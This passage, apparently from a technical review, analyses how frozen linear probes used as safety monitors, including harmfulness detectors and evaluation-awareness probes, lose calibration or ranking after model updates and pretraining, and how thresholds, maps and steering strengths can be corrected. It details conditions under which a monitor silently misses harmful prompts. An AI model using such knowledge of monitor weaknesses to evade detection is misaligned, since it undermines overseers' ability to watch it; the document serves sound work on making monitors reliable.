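| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | ×3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned to preference-trained | ×1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | ×0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The largest rise in the false positive rate was from 1.01% to 15.12%, in the first row. If benign scores are normally distributed with constant standard deviation, that corresponds to a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations. The same update almost doubled the share of harmful prompts the probe flagged, as we would expect if harmful and benign scores rose together. Similarly, in the worked example, with the threshold set for 1% false positives, a shift of 1 standard deviation raises the false positive rate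 to about 9% and detection from 37% to 75%.

The last row shows the opposite case, which is more dangerous for a safety monitor. The probe missed half of the harmful prompts it had caught before, yet an AUROC check would have shown almost no problem. This update also changed the model's position encoding, so the change in weights may not be the only cause.

How badly a frozen probe fails also depends on the layer. Shire and Kim tested other layers for seven of the updates, and the worst false-positive rate across those layers was 3 to 54 times its old value. AUROC also fell further at these layers than at the selected one, by up to 0.106.

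### Shift and spread together explain most of the damage

To test which part of the score change was responsible, Shire and Kim built a model that uses only the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. If these are μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, the model replaces each old score x by

μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the new values reach T.

The mean and standard deviation of the benign scores both matter because a threshold set for 1% false positives lies far out in the tail. Suppose the benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts the threshold T at 2.33. If the mean rises to 0.5, false positives go from 1% to about 3.4%. If the standard deviation also rises to 1.3, they reach about 8%.

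For the nine updates in the second half of their study, Shire and Kim wrote down their prediction before computing the scores. The model's predicted change in false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90% of 63 cells, which this time covered several layers per update. A version that used only the shift in the mean was that close in 73%. The rate hardly changed in many of those cells, which makes them easy to predict. Among the 22 cells where it did change, the full model was right in 17 and the mean-shift version in 9.

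The statistical model takes its means and standard deviations from the same benign prompts, scored after the update, so it can explain the probe's failure only after the fact. It is still good evidence that most of the failure comes from a shift in the benign scores and a change in their spread. It can't identify the cause of a wider spread, since growth of all activations and extra variance in one direction can both produce it.

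The concept remained readable. When Shire and Kim trained new probes on the updated models, the median change in AUROC relative to the frozen probes was only 0.002.

Their fine-tuning experiments show that a fixed probe can fail even when only a small part of the activation shift points along it. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25 steps on a safety dataset and, separately, on a general instruction dataset. They then measured the shift of the average benign activation in units of each coordinate's stored standard deviation. The shift had length 51 after safety training and 29 after general training. Its cosine with the probe direction was 0.041 and −0.001 respectively, so both shifts were almost at right angles to the probe. The component along the probe was about 2.1 after safety training and −0.03 after general training. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate was 21 times its target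 after safety training and 1.6 times after general training.

For the same reason, overall similarity between two sets of activations is a poor predictor of whether a frozen probe will fail. Between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, CKA similarity was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the probe's false-positive rate tripled. CKA subtracts the mean before comparing activations, so it can't detect a shift in the mean, which causes much of the failure.

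### How far this carries over to pretraining

The Llama pair is the closest of the 16 updates to continued pretraining because both models are base models, although the newer release changed the position encoding and the maximum text length. The frozen probe's AUROC was almost identical on both models. This suggests that they share a training history, since probes usually fail completely between models trained from different random starting weights. However, a single pair can't show how thresholds behave over a whole training run.

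The remaining updates all involve some form of fine-tuning, and how much they harm the probe seems to depend on the starting model. Ten of the 18 cells start from a base model, and the false-positive rate at least doubled in nine of them. In the eight that start from a post-trained model, it doubled in one and fell by more than half in another. Shire and Kim warn against reading much into such differences, because the prompt format and the tokens the probe averages over also differed between the two halves of their study.

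*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on several stages of OLMo to detect whether the model is being evaluated. The probe directions of the three post-trained stages had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with each other, but only 0.72 with the base model's direction at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. Sampling noise can't explain that gap, because it would also have lowered the similarity among the post-trained stages.

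Post-training seems to change activations sharply at its first step and then very little. Pretraining changes the model through many small updates over a much longer period, with no equivalent of that first step, and the mean, outliers and variance of the activations all drift. The same arithmetic of midpoint, gap and spread applies to pretraining as to a model update, but the factors of 3 or 17 do not carry over.

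### AUROC falls often after light fine-tuning

Duan found much more damage to rankings. The study trained probes for four properties of a prompt on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then applied them to modified copies of the same models. Some copies were quantised, so their weights (and in one case also their activations) were stored with fewer bits. Others were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the weight matrices, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model. The study covered 2,520 combinations of model, property, modification, layer and random seed.

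| Type of update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

We would expect this contrast from the geometry, because fine-tuning changes the model's computation while quantisation aims to preserve it. Fragility also depended on the concept. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes requests and 8% for the difference between truly unsafe requests and safe ones that only sound unsafe. Duan suggests that narrow features such as personal information may lie along low-variance directions that training displaces easily. However, one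 of the three fine-tuning datasets trained the models to rewrite text containing personal information, which may explain part of the effect.

Here too, most of the information remained in the activations. Duan retrained probes on the updated activations in 42 cells, and the retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

Duan's 43% seems to conflict with the nearly constant AUROCs measured by Shire and Kim, who also fine-tuned a model with LoRA at the same rank and found no large drop at the selected layer. Differences in how the probes were built probably explain much of the gap. Duan trained each probe on at most about 600 examples, fewer than the number of coordinates, and used only the activation at the last token of the prompt. Shire and Kim used 3,200 prompts, averaged the activations over many tokens, and chose the layer and the strength of regularisation (a penalty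 on large weights) that gave the best AUROC.

Two further results support this reading. When Shire and Kim used a standard, weaker penalty, the largest AUROC drop at any layer grew from 0.106 to 0.157. This fits the two-dimensional example, because a weaker penalty lets a probe rely more on noise cancellation that stops working when the covariance changes. Token position also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes for a text's authorship between base models and their post-trained versions. At tokens inside the text, the probes lost on average at most 0.15 standard deviations of class separation at every depth. At the last token of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer, they transferred only partially.

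A probe's design may therefore determine whether a model update disrupts only its threshold or also its ranking of examples. Duan's results support the claim that even a little training can make a frozen probe stale, but they don't show how fast this happens in pretraining. LoRA restricts the change to a few directions in each weight matrix, whereas pretraining can change every weight.

### Evidence from pretraining checkpoints

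No published study seems to have fitted an ordinary linear probe on one pretraining checkpoint of a large language model and tested it on later checkpoints without changing the probe or its threshold. Existing studies measure only parts of the problem.

Many concepts become easier to read as pretraining continues. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes on checkpoints of Olmo 3 to detect whether a statement is true. With a million labelled examples, the 7-billion-parameter model's probe error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first training stage, and to 0.111 in the released base model. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.072. A frozen truth probe could keep the same AUROC over this period and still fall far behind one newly trained on the later checkpoint. The period also fails the test for an unchanged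 concept, because the concept became more readable.

The directions that represent concepts also turn. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) fitted the rotation R that best aligns the activations of Pythia 70M at two points in one training run. The distance between R and the identity matrix was 16.81. For models trained from different random seeds, it was about 32, the value for a completely random rotation in 512 dimensions. For any rotation,

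‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 · trace(R),

so a distance of 16.81 means that a direction keeps, on average, a cosine of 0.72 with its original position. If that applied to the probe in the worked example, with equal variance in all directions, its AUROC would fall from 0.92 to about 0.85. This is only a rough guide, because a particular concept may turn by more or less than the average.

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein et al. (2023) also found large angles in BERT. They trained new linear probes for nine language tasks at many checkpoints of five models. The angle between the subspaces that the probes used could be about 60 degrees within a single training run, and was above 80 degrees between models with different seeds. Because the probes were retrained, part of each angle may come from changes in covariance or from noise.

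*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Probes that matched a model at one point in its training fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 further steps, for all three random seeds. A linear map fitted without labels restored their accuracy, so the information was still there. Correcting for rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, so the activations had also stretched or sheared.

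This result is stronger evidence than any from fine-tuning that continued training can completely ruin a frozen probe. But the models appear to be the 8-layer transformers that Dingeto trained from scratch on stories with a fixed template. Their activations have 256 coordinates, and the training runs whose length the paper reports lasted 3,000 steps, so 1,500 steps may be half of a model's training. For a model like Olmo 3, which trained for more than a million steps, 1,500 steps late in training would change the weights far less.

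### Transfer across Olmo 3 and Apertus checkpoints

The most extensive test on large pretraining checkpoints gives a more optimistic result, but with a different kind of probe. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, without having it generate an answer. The main probe is a small transformer. Each layer takes the previous layer's output and adds a learned projection of the language model's activations at the corresponding depth. The probe predicts the chance of success from its final layer's output at the last token. It therefore reads the activations of many layers and every token, and processes them nonlinearly.

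Liu and colleagues trained this probe on one checkpoint and applied it unchanged to later ones, on six benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and code. Its AUROC on later checkpoints was between 0.735 and 0.785 for Olmo 3 7B and between 0.716 and 0.768 for Apertus 8B. The probe from step 200,000 of Olmo 3 scored 0.764 on its own checkpoint and 0.751 on the last one.

These numbers are high enough to show that some relation between activations and success persists over more than a million steps, but they don't establish that a linear probe would transfer. The study's plain linear probes, which fitted one regression per layer and averaged the predictions, reached an average AUROC of only 0.58 even on the checkpoint they were trained on, so their performance had little room to fall. How a probe reads the model also affects how long it lasts. The AUROC of a probe that used LoRA to adapt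 the language model's own weights fell from 0.674 at step 200,000 to 0.568 at the end.

What the probe predicts also changes during training, because the model learns to answer questions it used to get wrong. A drop in AUROC could come from that as well as from a change in geometry. The earliest Olmo 3 checkpoint tested was at step 200,000, so the test misses the early period when massive activations appear and the effective rank collapses.

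Even with this robust probe, the level of the predictions drifted more than their ranking. On Apertus, the AUROC of the probe from step 400,000 fell from 0.781 on its own checkpoint to 0.743 on the final one, while its mean squared error rose from 0.080 to 0.138. A new probe trained on the final checkpoint had an error of 0.109, so about half of the rise came from the final checkpoint being harder to predict and half from using the old probe.

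In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues also found that a probe can keep most of its ranking ability while its predicted scores become inaccurate. They damaged the Olmo 3 checkpoint at step 800,000 by adding random noise to its weights. With the stronger noise, the model's average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe's average prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.79 to 0.76, so monitoring AUROC alone would have missed most of the error in the predicted scores.

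## Telling a change of geometry from a change of concept, and correcting for it

A frozen probe can fail on a later checkpoint because the activations shifted, stretched or turned, or because the model no longer represents the concept as it did. To find out which, we can undo one kind of change at a time and check whether the old probe works again. If it works after we subtract a shift, the shift caused the failure. If even a new probe trained on the later checkpoint fails, the concept is no longer linearly readable at that layer.

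### How a probe and a steering vector carry over

Suppose that a text with activation h at the earlier checkpoint has the activation

h′ = Ah + m

at the later one, where A is an invertible d by d matrix and m is a fixed vector. A stretches and turns the cloud of activations, and m moves its centre. Real checkpoints follow this rule only approximately, because training also moves individual texts in ways that no single matrix can describe.

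A steering vector v is a difference between activations. If h₁ − h₂ = v, then

h₁′ − h₂′ = (Ah₁ + m) − (Ah₂ + m) = Av.

The steering vector therefore becomes Av, and the shift m cancels.

For a probe, we want new weights and a new constant that give every text its old score. Solving the rule for h gives h = A⁻¹(h′ − m), so

w · h + b = w · A⁻¹(h′ − m) + b = w′ · h′ + b − w′ · m, where w′ = A⁻ᵀw.

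A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The probe's weights become w′, its constant becomes b′ = b − w′ · m, and its threshold stays the same.

If A is a pure rotation, its inverse equals its transpose, so probes and steering vectors rotate in the same way. Uneven stretching changes them differently. Suppose the probe w and the steering vector v are both (1, 1), and the first coordinate is an outlier that grows tenfold. The steering vector becomes (10, 1) and the probe becomes (0.1, 1), so they now point 79 degrees apart. Adding the steering vector still raises the probe's score by 2, as before. Transforming the probe like the steering vector would make its weight on the outlier 100 times too large.

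The steering rule also assumes that later layers respond to Av as they used to respond to v. The algebra doesn't establish this, and it may not hold because those layers keep training too.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) give evidence in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the choice of rule matters. They compared finished models from different families instead of checkpoints of one model. They fitted linear maps between the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on 12,800 neutral texts, without concept labels. A map between spaces of different sizes has no inverse, so they fitted a second map in the opposite direction and used its transpose for probes. They then used the maps to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment between models.

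The table shows how well the carried-over direction worked, as a share of what the receiving model's own direction achieved. For probes, performance is measured as AUROC minus 0.5, the chance level.

| Concept and models | Probe, by the probe rule | Probe, by the steering rule | Steering, by the steering rule | Steering, by the probe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
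| Truthfulness, Gemma to Llama | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Sentiment, Llama to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Sentiment, Llama to Gemma | 0.86 | −0.10 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Sentiment, Gemma to Qwen | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

Steering worked better under the steering rule than under the probe rule in all 12 combinations of concept and model pair. Probes mapped into Gemma with the steering rule were close to useless. When Sadeghi and Becker restricted the map to a rotation, for which the two rules agree, probes did about as well as they had under the probe rule in 10 of the 12 combinations.

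Within a single model, the best direction for probing also worked poorly as a steering vector. For truthfulness, it changed the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between the class means did, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. A corrected probe therefore can't replace a corrected steering vector.

Two checkpoints of one model should be more alike than Llama and Gemma are, so using the wrong rule may cause smaller errors between checkpoints. But a few outlier coordinates grow during pretraining, and that kind of stretch makes the two rules give different results.

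### Six corrections and what each success shows

The corrections below run from the most restricted to the most flexible.

| Correction | Data needed | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Texts without the concept | The probe still ranks texts well enough, and the level or spread of its scores changed |
| Subtract the new mean | Unlabelled texts with the original class mix | The whole cloud shifted |
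| Standardise each coordinate again | Unlabelled texts with the original class mix | Single coordinates, such as outliers, shifted or changed scale |
| Fit a rotation | The same texts run through both checkpoints | The cloud turned but kept its shape |
| Fit a full affine map | The same texts run through both checkpoints | The old score is still a linear function of the activations |
| Train a new probe | Labelled texts | The concept is linearly readable, perhaps in a new way |

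Subtracting the new mean shifts every score by the same amount, so, like resetting the threshold, it can't change AUROC. Resetting the threshold also corrects for a change in the spread of the scores, which subtracting the mean does not. If only resetting the threshold works, the spread has probably changed.

Standardising again can improve the ranking because it changes each coordinate's effective weight. In the previous section's example, an outlier coordinate's standard deviation rose from 5 to 50 and AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.84. Replacing the stored value of 5 with 50 divides that coordinate's effective weight by ten and restores AUROC to 0.92.

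Standardising can't repair the two-dimensional example in which the covariance between the coordinates changed from 4 to −4, because both variances are still 5. Suppose the covariance changed because the second coordinate switched sign on every text. Running the same texts through both checkpoints shows that the sign switched, and a map fitted on the two sets of activations turns the old probe, (5, −4), into (5, 4), which is the best probe at the later checkpoint. Orthogonal Procrustes, the usual method for fitting a rotation, also allows sign switches.

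A new probe trained at the later checkpoint is the reference for judging the others. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.90 at its own checkpoint and 0.75 at a later one. At the later checkpoint, an affine map raises its AUROC to 0.88, and a new probe reaches 0.95. The change of geometry then accounts for 0.13 of the 0.15 drop. The new probe also beats the original 0.90, which suggests that the concept itself became easier to detect, so it does not count as unchanged.

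### Simple corrections after model updates

Shire and Kim tried the simpler corrections on the updated models in the first half of their study. Resetting the threshold using each updated model's scores on 1,000 stored benign prompts brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine combinations of update and dataset.

Resetting the threshold did not always restore detection. On the base version of Mistral 7B, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts in one dataset and 71% in the other. On the instruct version, with the reset threshold, it caught 35% and 63%. AUROC fell by at most 0.006 on either dataset, so detection can get noticeably worse among the highest-scoring texts while AUROC barely changes.

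After standardising again on a balanced set of harmful and benign prompts, the false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target. Subtracting the new mean alone gave about 76% of the improvement, pooled over seven updates on one dataset. This suggests that most of the damage came from a shift in the mean, but the estimate is uncertain because the improvement from standardising was indistinguishable from zero in five of the seven updates. The share is not meaningful for those five individually.

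Both corrections depend on the mix of classes in the reference texts. Suppose a probe's scores have a standard deviation of 1 in each class and average −1 for benign texts and +1 for harmful ones. The probe was trained on equal numbers of both, so its stored mean corresponds to a score of 0. A threshold of 1.33 flags 1% of benign texts. If we replace the stored mean with the mean of benign texts alone, every score rises by 1, and the probe flags about 9% of benign texts even though the model has not changed.

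Shire and Kim found errors of this size when they standardised on traffic containing only 1% harmful prompts. The false-positive rate was 4.7 to 9.8 times its target on one dataset and 22 to 24 times on the other. In eight of the nine combinations, this was worse than no correction.

A threshold set on unlabelled traffic has a similar problem when the class mix changes. Shire and Kim also tried keeping the threshold at the same rank among the traffic's scores. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to 0.12 to 0.31 times its target, and the probe missed more harmful prompts. They cite another study's result that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can be right for every update. Researchers who study pretraining checkpoints can largely avoid the problem by running the same texts through every checkpoint.

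### Fitted maps restore rankings more reliably than thresholds

The strongest evidence for a full affine map comes from Dingeto, whose probes fell to near chance within 1,500 more training steps. Fitting the map on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations restored their accuracy in all nine cases. Three of these cases appear to compare a model with a later checkpoint of itself, one for each random seed, and the other six compare models trained from different seeds.

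Dingeto does not name the model used in this experiment. It was most likely the previous section's small transformer, which was trained on stories, because the study's other trained model, Pythia 160M, starts from a single set of pretrained weights and could not easily provide pairs of models with unrelated starting points.

A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Maps of rank 1 or 4, which can change only one or four directions, recovered almost nothing. Nearly full recovery required a non-rotational change of rank 16 to 64, so the activations changed shape along dozens of directions. These results cover three pairs of models, only one of which consists of two checkpoints from the same run, so they are weak evidence about how much of the change during pretraining is rotation.

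The same experiments include a case that no map could repair. Dingeto added a training objective that pulled the activations towards a lossy reconstruction of themselves. Newly trained probes then lost accuracy too, so the information was gone, but the model's perplexity did not change. A model can therefore lose readable content without any sign of it in the training loss.

Duan tested repairs on larger models after fine-tuning, fitting one map for each model, update and layer from the same unlabelled prompts before and after the update, then applying the frozen probe to the mapped activations. Of 216 combinations, 105 needed no repair, and the map repaired the other 111. For probes that detect personal information, AUROC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15 from 0.855 before the update, and the map restored it to between 0.853 and 0.861.

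Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but the median results were well above it. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of texts made the probes much worse, so the map must have captured a real correspondence between the two models.

Shire and Kim got less favourable results with similar maps. They kept the probe and its threshold frozen and tried a rotation and a ridge map (a linear map fitted with a penalty on large entries). The table shows how often the false-positive rate still missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5.

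| Updates | Ridge map | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the study | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second half of the study | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Their own fine-tuned models | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

These results are compatible, because Duan tested whether the probe ranked texts correctly, while Shire and Kim tested whether a fixed threshold still gave the right error rate. A small change in the average or spread of the scores can move that rate far from its target without changing AUROC. For example, if a map narrows the spread of bell-shaped scores by 20%, a threshold that used to flag 1% of benign texts flags only 0.2%.

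A ridge map's penalty could narrow the scores like this, because it pulls the mapped activations towards their mean. Shire and Kim found mixed support for this. With weakly regularised probes at five layers, a rotation came closer to the target than the ridge map in all seven updates, but with their main probes across all layers it did so in only two.

After a rotation, the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores predicted the remaining false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in every case. The remaining error therefore again came from a shift and a change of spread in those scores, and resetting the threshold after the rotation should remove most of it.

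Maps do not always restore the ranking either. Shire and Kim describe another study that reused probes through the post-training of Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B. Alignment without labels closed much of the gap to a newly trained probe, but it sometimes levelled off below the new probe's performance or did worse than the original probe with no alignment.

### What a flexible map can hide

In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a full affine map has about 16.8 million free parameters, and a rotation with a shift has about 8.4 million. With 1,000 texts, an affine map can usually reproduce the old activations of those texts exactly, even if the new activations are unrelated to them. Only held-out texts can therefore test whether the map captures a real relationship between the two sets of activations.

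A map can pass this test even when the concept has changed. Suppose an earlier checkpoint has a direction for harmful requests, and a later one instead has separate directions for words such as "poison" and "weapon". A flexible map can add up the word directions to rebuild the old score, so the old probe works again even though the model itself no longer combines them. A newly trained probe can succeed for the same reason.

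A restored probe therefore shows only that the concept is as readable as before. Testing whether the concept still affects the model's behaviour in the same way requires an intervention, such as steering along Av. Pythia's untrained step 0 checkpoint can again serve as a baseline for readability. If a map from that checkpoint restores a probe almost as well as a map from a trained checkpoint, the probe probably relies on surface features of the text.

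If a map fails and a new probe succeeds, the concept may still be unchanged, because the map may fit texts about that concept poorly. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on neutral text, where the maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in held-out activations. On the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, the maps explained only 13% to 47%.

### Reading the cosine between two directions

Researchers often compare directions from two models or checkpoints by cosine similarity. If a concept's direction is the average activation of texts that have the concept, without subtracting the average of texts that don't, a shared mean inflates the cosine, as it does for unrelated tokens. For example, if the shared mean has length 10 and the two concept parts have length 1 and are at right angles to it and to each other, the cosine is 0.99. Subtracting the mean reduces it to 0.

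*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* avoids this problem by averaging the activation differences within 16 pairs of prompts, which cancels any vector common to all activations. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The cosines of 0.72 and 0.83 between the base and post-trained versions of Olmo 3, reported in the previous section, correspond to angles of about 44 and 34 degrees. The post-trained versions were less than 4 degrees apart.

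The direction clearly moved during the first stage of post-training, but probes separated the two kinds of prompt better after that stage than in the base model, so the movement doesn't mean the model lost the concept. The post-trained versions have nearly identical directions, but a fixed threshold might still not carry over between them, because the subtraction also removes any shift in the mean.

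One way to interpret such an angle is to compare it with the angles for unrelated concepts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did this for probes that detect unsafe prompts. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one instruction-tuned and one distilled (trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model). The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees. In the distilled models, 38 control directions built from labels unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts, so the turn was probably a general change of geometry.

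The frozen probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, however far the direction turned. In the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the classes, more than the 82% to 86% they would have kept if the turn alone had determined the loss. Tsatsos suggests that the direction turned partly towards directions along which the prompts barely vary.

Steering can also work when the cosine is very low. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen into Gemma, the transferred vectors had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, yet steered Gemma 72% and 70% as strongly as that vector did. Most of the length of Gemma's own vector seems to lie along directions unrelated to sentiment, which lowers the cosine without adding to the steering effect.

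## Why a fixed steering strength changes its effect

A steering vector from an earlier checkpoint gives a direction, but not the right strength for a later checkpoint. If the activations have grown since researchers chose the strength α, the same α in h + α · v has a weaker effect, or a stronger one if they have shrunk.

### How normalisation makes the push relative

Suppose the steering vector v is at right angles to the activation h, as two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions nearly are. The steered activation then has length √(‖h‖² + α²‖v‖²). Since the next block's RMSNorm divides by this length, the steering vector's share of the normalised input is

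α‖v‖ / √(‖h‖² + α²‖v‖²),

or about α‖v‖ / ‖h‖ for a small push. If v has length 5 and α is 1, the share is about 10% for an activation of length 50 and about 20% for one of length 25.

If the steering vector v is not at right angles to the residual stream h, only part of v has an effect. The component along h changes the stream's length, and normalisation removes that change. The perpendicular component changes the stream's direction. When v and h are 60 degrees apart, the perpendicular component has 87% of v's length.

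Strong steering also shrinks the text's own contribution to the activation after normalisation, to 71% of its former size when the added vector is as long as the original activation. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as the steering strength α grows, the model's next-token scores approach those it would compute from the normalised steering vector alone, whatever the prompt.

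OLMo 2 is a partial exception, because its MLPs read the residual stream without normalising it first. Doubling both h and αv roughly quadruples the output of a gated MLP, but OLMo 2 then normalises that output, which removes the factor of four. The ratio between the lengths of h and αv therefore still matters most.

### When a single outlier grows

The norm in this ratio includes outlier coordinates, which can grow while the rest of the activation stays the same. Suppose the ordinary coordinates have a combined norm of 20, one outlier grows from 20 to 100, and the steering vector has a norm of 5 and is zero on the outlier coordinate.

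| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coordinates | 20 | 20 |
| Outlier | 20 | 100 |
| Total norm | 28.3 | 102.0 |
| Steering vector, as a share of the total norm | 18% | 5% |
| Steering vector, as a share of the ordinary coordinates | 25% | 25% |

To keep its share of the total norm constant, the steering vector would have to be 3.6 times as long. Its norm would then be 18, which is 90% of the norm of the ordinary coordinates.

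The right measure depends on how later blocks use the outlier. In the models that Qiu and colleagues studied, the learned gain after RMSNorm almost removes the outlier, so the next block receives the ordinary coordinates and the steering vector, both 3.6 times smaller than before. If the block's weights have grown to compensate, it responds to both as it did at the earlier checkpoint. In that case α should stay the same, and rescaling it by the total norm would make the steering 3.6 times too strong.

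If the weights have not compensated, the vector has a smaller absolute effect. This matters most at the output, because softmax depends on the absolute differences between scores. A score advantage of 3.6 would shrink to 1, so a token that was 37 times as likely as another would become only 2.7 times as likely. Rescaling the vector would restore its effect on the scores, but the text's own effect would still be 3.6 times smaller. Such underconfidence raises the training loss, so the weights probably compensate somewhat when an outlier grows over many thousands of steps. Steering both checkpoints at several strengths would show which measure of strength makes the two response curves line up.

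The steering vector can also have a component on the outlier coordinate. Suppose v has length 3 on the ordinary coordinates and 4 on the outlier, for a total length of 5. If every activation's outlier value grows fivefold, a vector re-estimated at the later checkpoint has lengths 3 and 20, for a total of about 20. When each vector is scaled to 10% of the total activation norm at its own checkpoint, the push on the ordinary coordinates changes only from 1.7 to 1.5, because the larger norm nearly offsets the vector's smaller share on those coordinates. Using the old vector at the later checkpoint would instead raise the push to 6.1.

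### Norms across models, tokens and layers

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered three finished models with directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into many rarely active features. Each direction had length one, so the coefficient was the length of the vector added to the activations. They chose each model's range of coefficients based on its average activation norm.

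| Model and layer | Average norm | Largest coefficient | Coefficient as a share of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, layer 20 | 1,577 | 1,000 | 63% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 772 | 400 | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | 35 | 10 | 29% |

The largest coefficient for Llama, 10, would be only 0.6% of the average norm in Qwen.

Norms also differ between tokens. In Qwen, the average norm was 1,577 for prompt tokens but about 840 for generated tokens. A push of 1,000 at right angles to a vector of length 1,577 would lengthen it by a factor of 1.18, but the measured factor was 1.57. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute the difference to the smaller norms of generated tokens. This explanation is doubtful because they say they measured the factor on prompt tokens.

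A few prompt tokens with extremely long vectors would explain it better. If 19 vectors have length 840 and one has length 15,600, their average length is about 1,577, and the push makes each of the 19 about 1.56 times as long. The long vector could belong to the first token, which *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) found to have an unusual norm in Llama and Qwen models. If so, a strength set as a share of that average would push a typical token almost twice as hard as intended.

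Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, searched for the smallest coefficient that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points, trying the same coefficients, from 0.25 to 20, at every layer. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, where they reported an activation norm of about 75, 73 of 100 features reached the target. At layer 24, where they reported a norm of about 188, most of the coefficients made the output incoherent.

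Khan and colleagues' formula adds a coefficient α times a feature's direction to the activation, so a coefficient of 20 is about 27% of the norm at layer 22 and 11% at layer 24. The larger norm at layer 24 therefore makes each coefficient weaker relative to the activation, although they say it made each one about 2.5 times as strong. If their code instead multiplied the coefficient by the norm, the relative push would be the same at both layers. The incoherent output is more likely due to layer 24 being 92% of the way through the model, which leaves few later blocks to correct for the push.

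Their other results fit the derivation better. The share of features that no coefficient moved far enough rose from 12% at layer 20 to 27% at layer 22, and in the 9B model from 3% at layer 20 to 46% at layer 36. We would expect this if norms grow with depth and a fixed coefficient therefore has a weaker effect.

The two studies report very different norms for Gemma 2 2B, 772 at layer 20 and about 75 at layer 22. Averaging over different tokens could account for part of the gap, so a published norm is hard to reuse unless we know which tokens it covers.

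### Strength as a share of the norm or of the class gap

Several recent studies report a relative strength instead of a raw coefficient. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines it as

η = |α| · m / r,

where m is the length of the steering vector and r is the average activation norm at that layer. Raj scaled the vectors for seven behaviours to the same length within each layer. This makes α comparable between behaviours, but not between layers or models, because r still differs. With α = 2 and m = 5, η is 0.2 if r is 50 and 0.1 if r is 100.

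Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, build the norm into the intervention itself:

h′ = h + c · ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

Here c is the length of the added vector as a share of the activation norm. Their experiments show that steering with a fixed raw coefficient can make larger models look easier to steer. When they steered Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters this way, the effect grew steadily with model size, but the length of the vector relative to the activation ranged from 0.12 to 0.27, with no clear relation to size. When they set the strength relative to the norm and used separate concepts to choose the layer and strength, steering worked at every size, with no significant trend across sizes.

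Raw units were only one cause of the apparent trend. Wu and colleagues found no significant trend, even with raw units and a fixed layer, when they compared each target concept with a control concept and used all 24 concepts. Steerability that seems to emerge across training checkpoints may likewise partly reflect a change in norm, in the measure of success or in the best layer.

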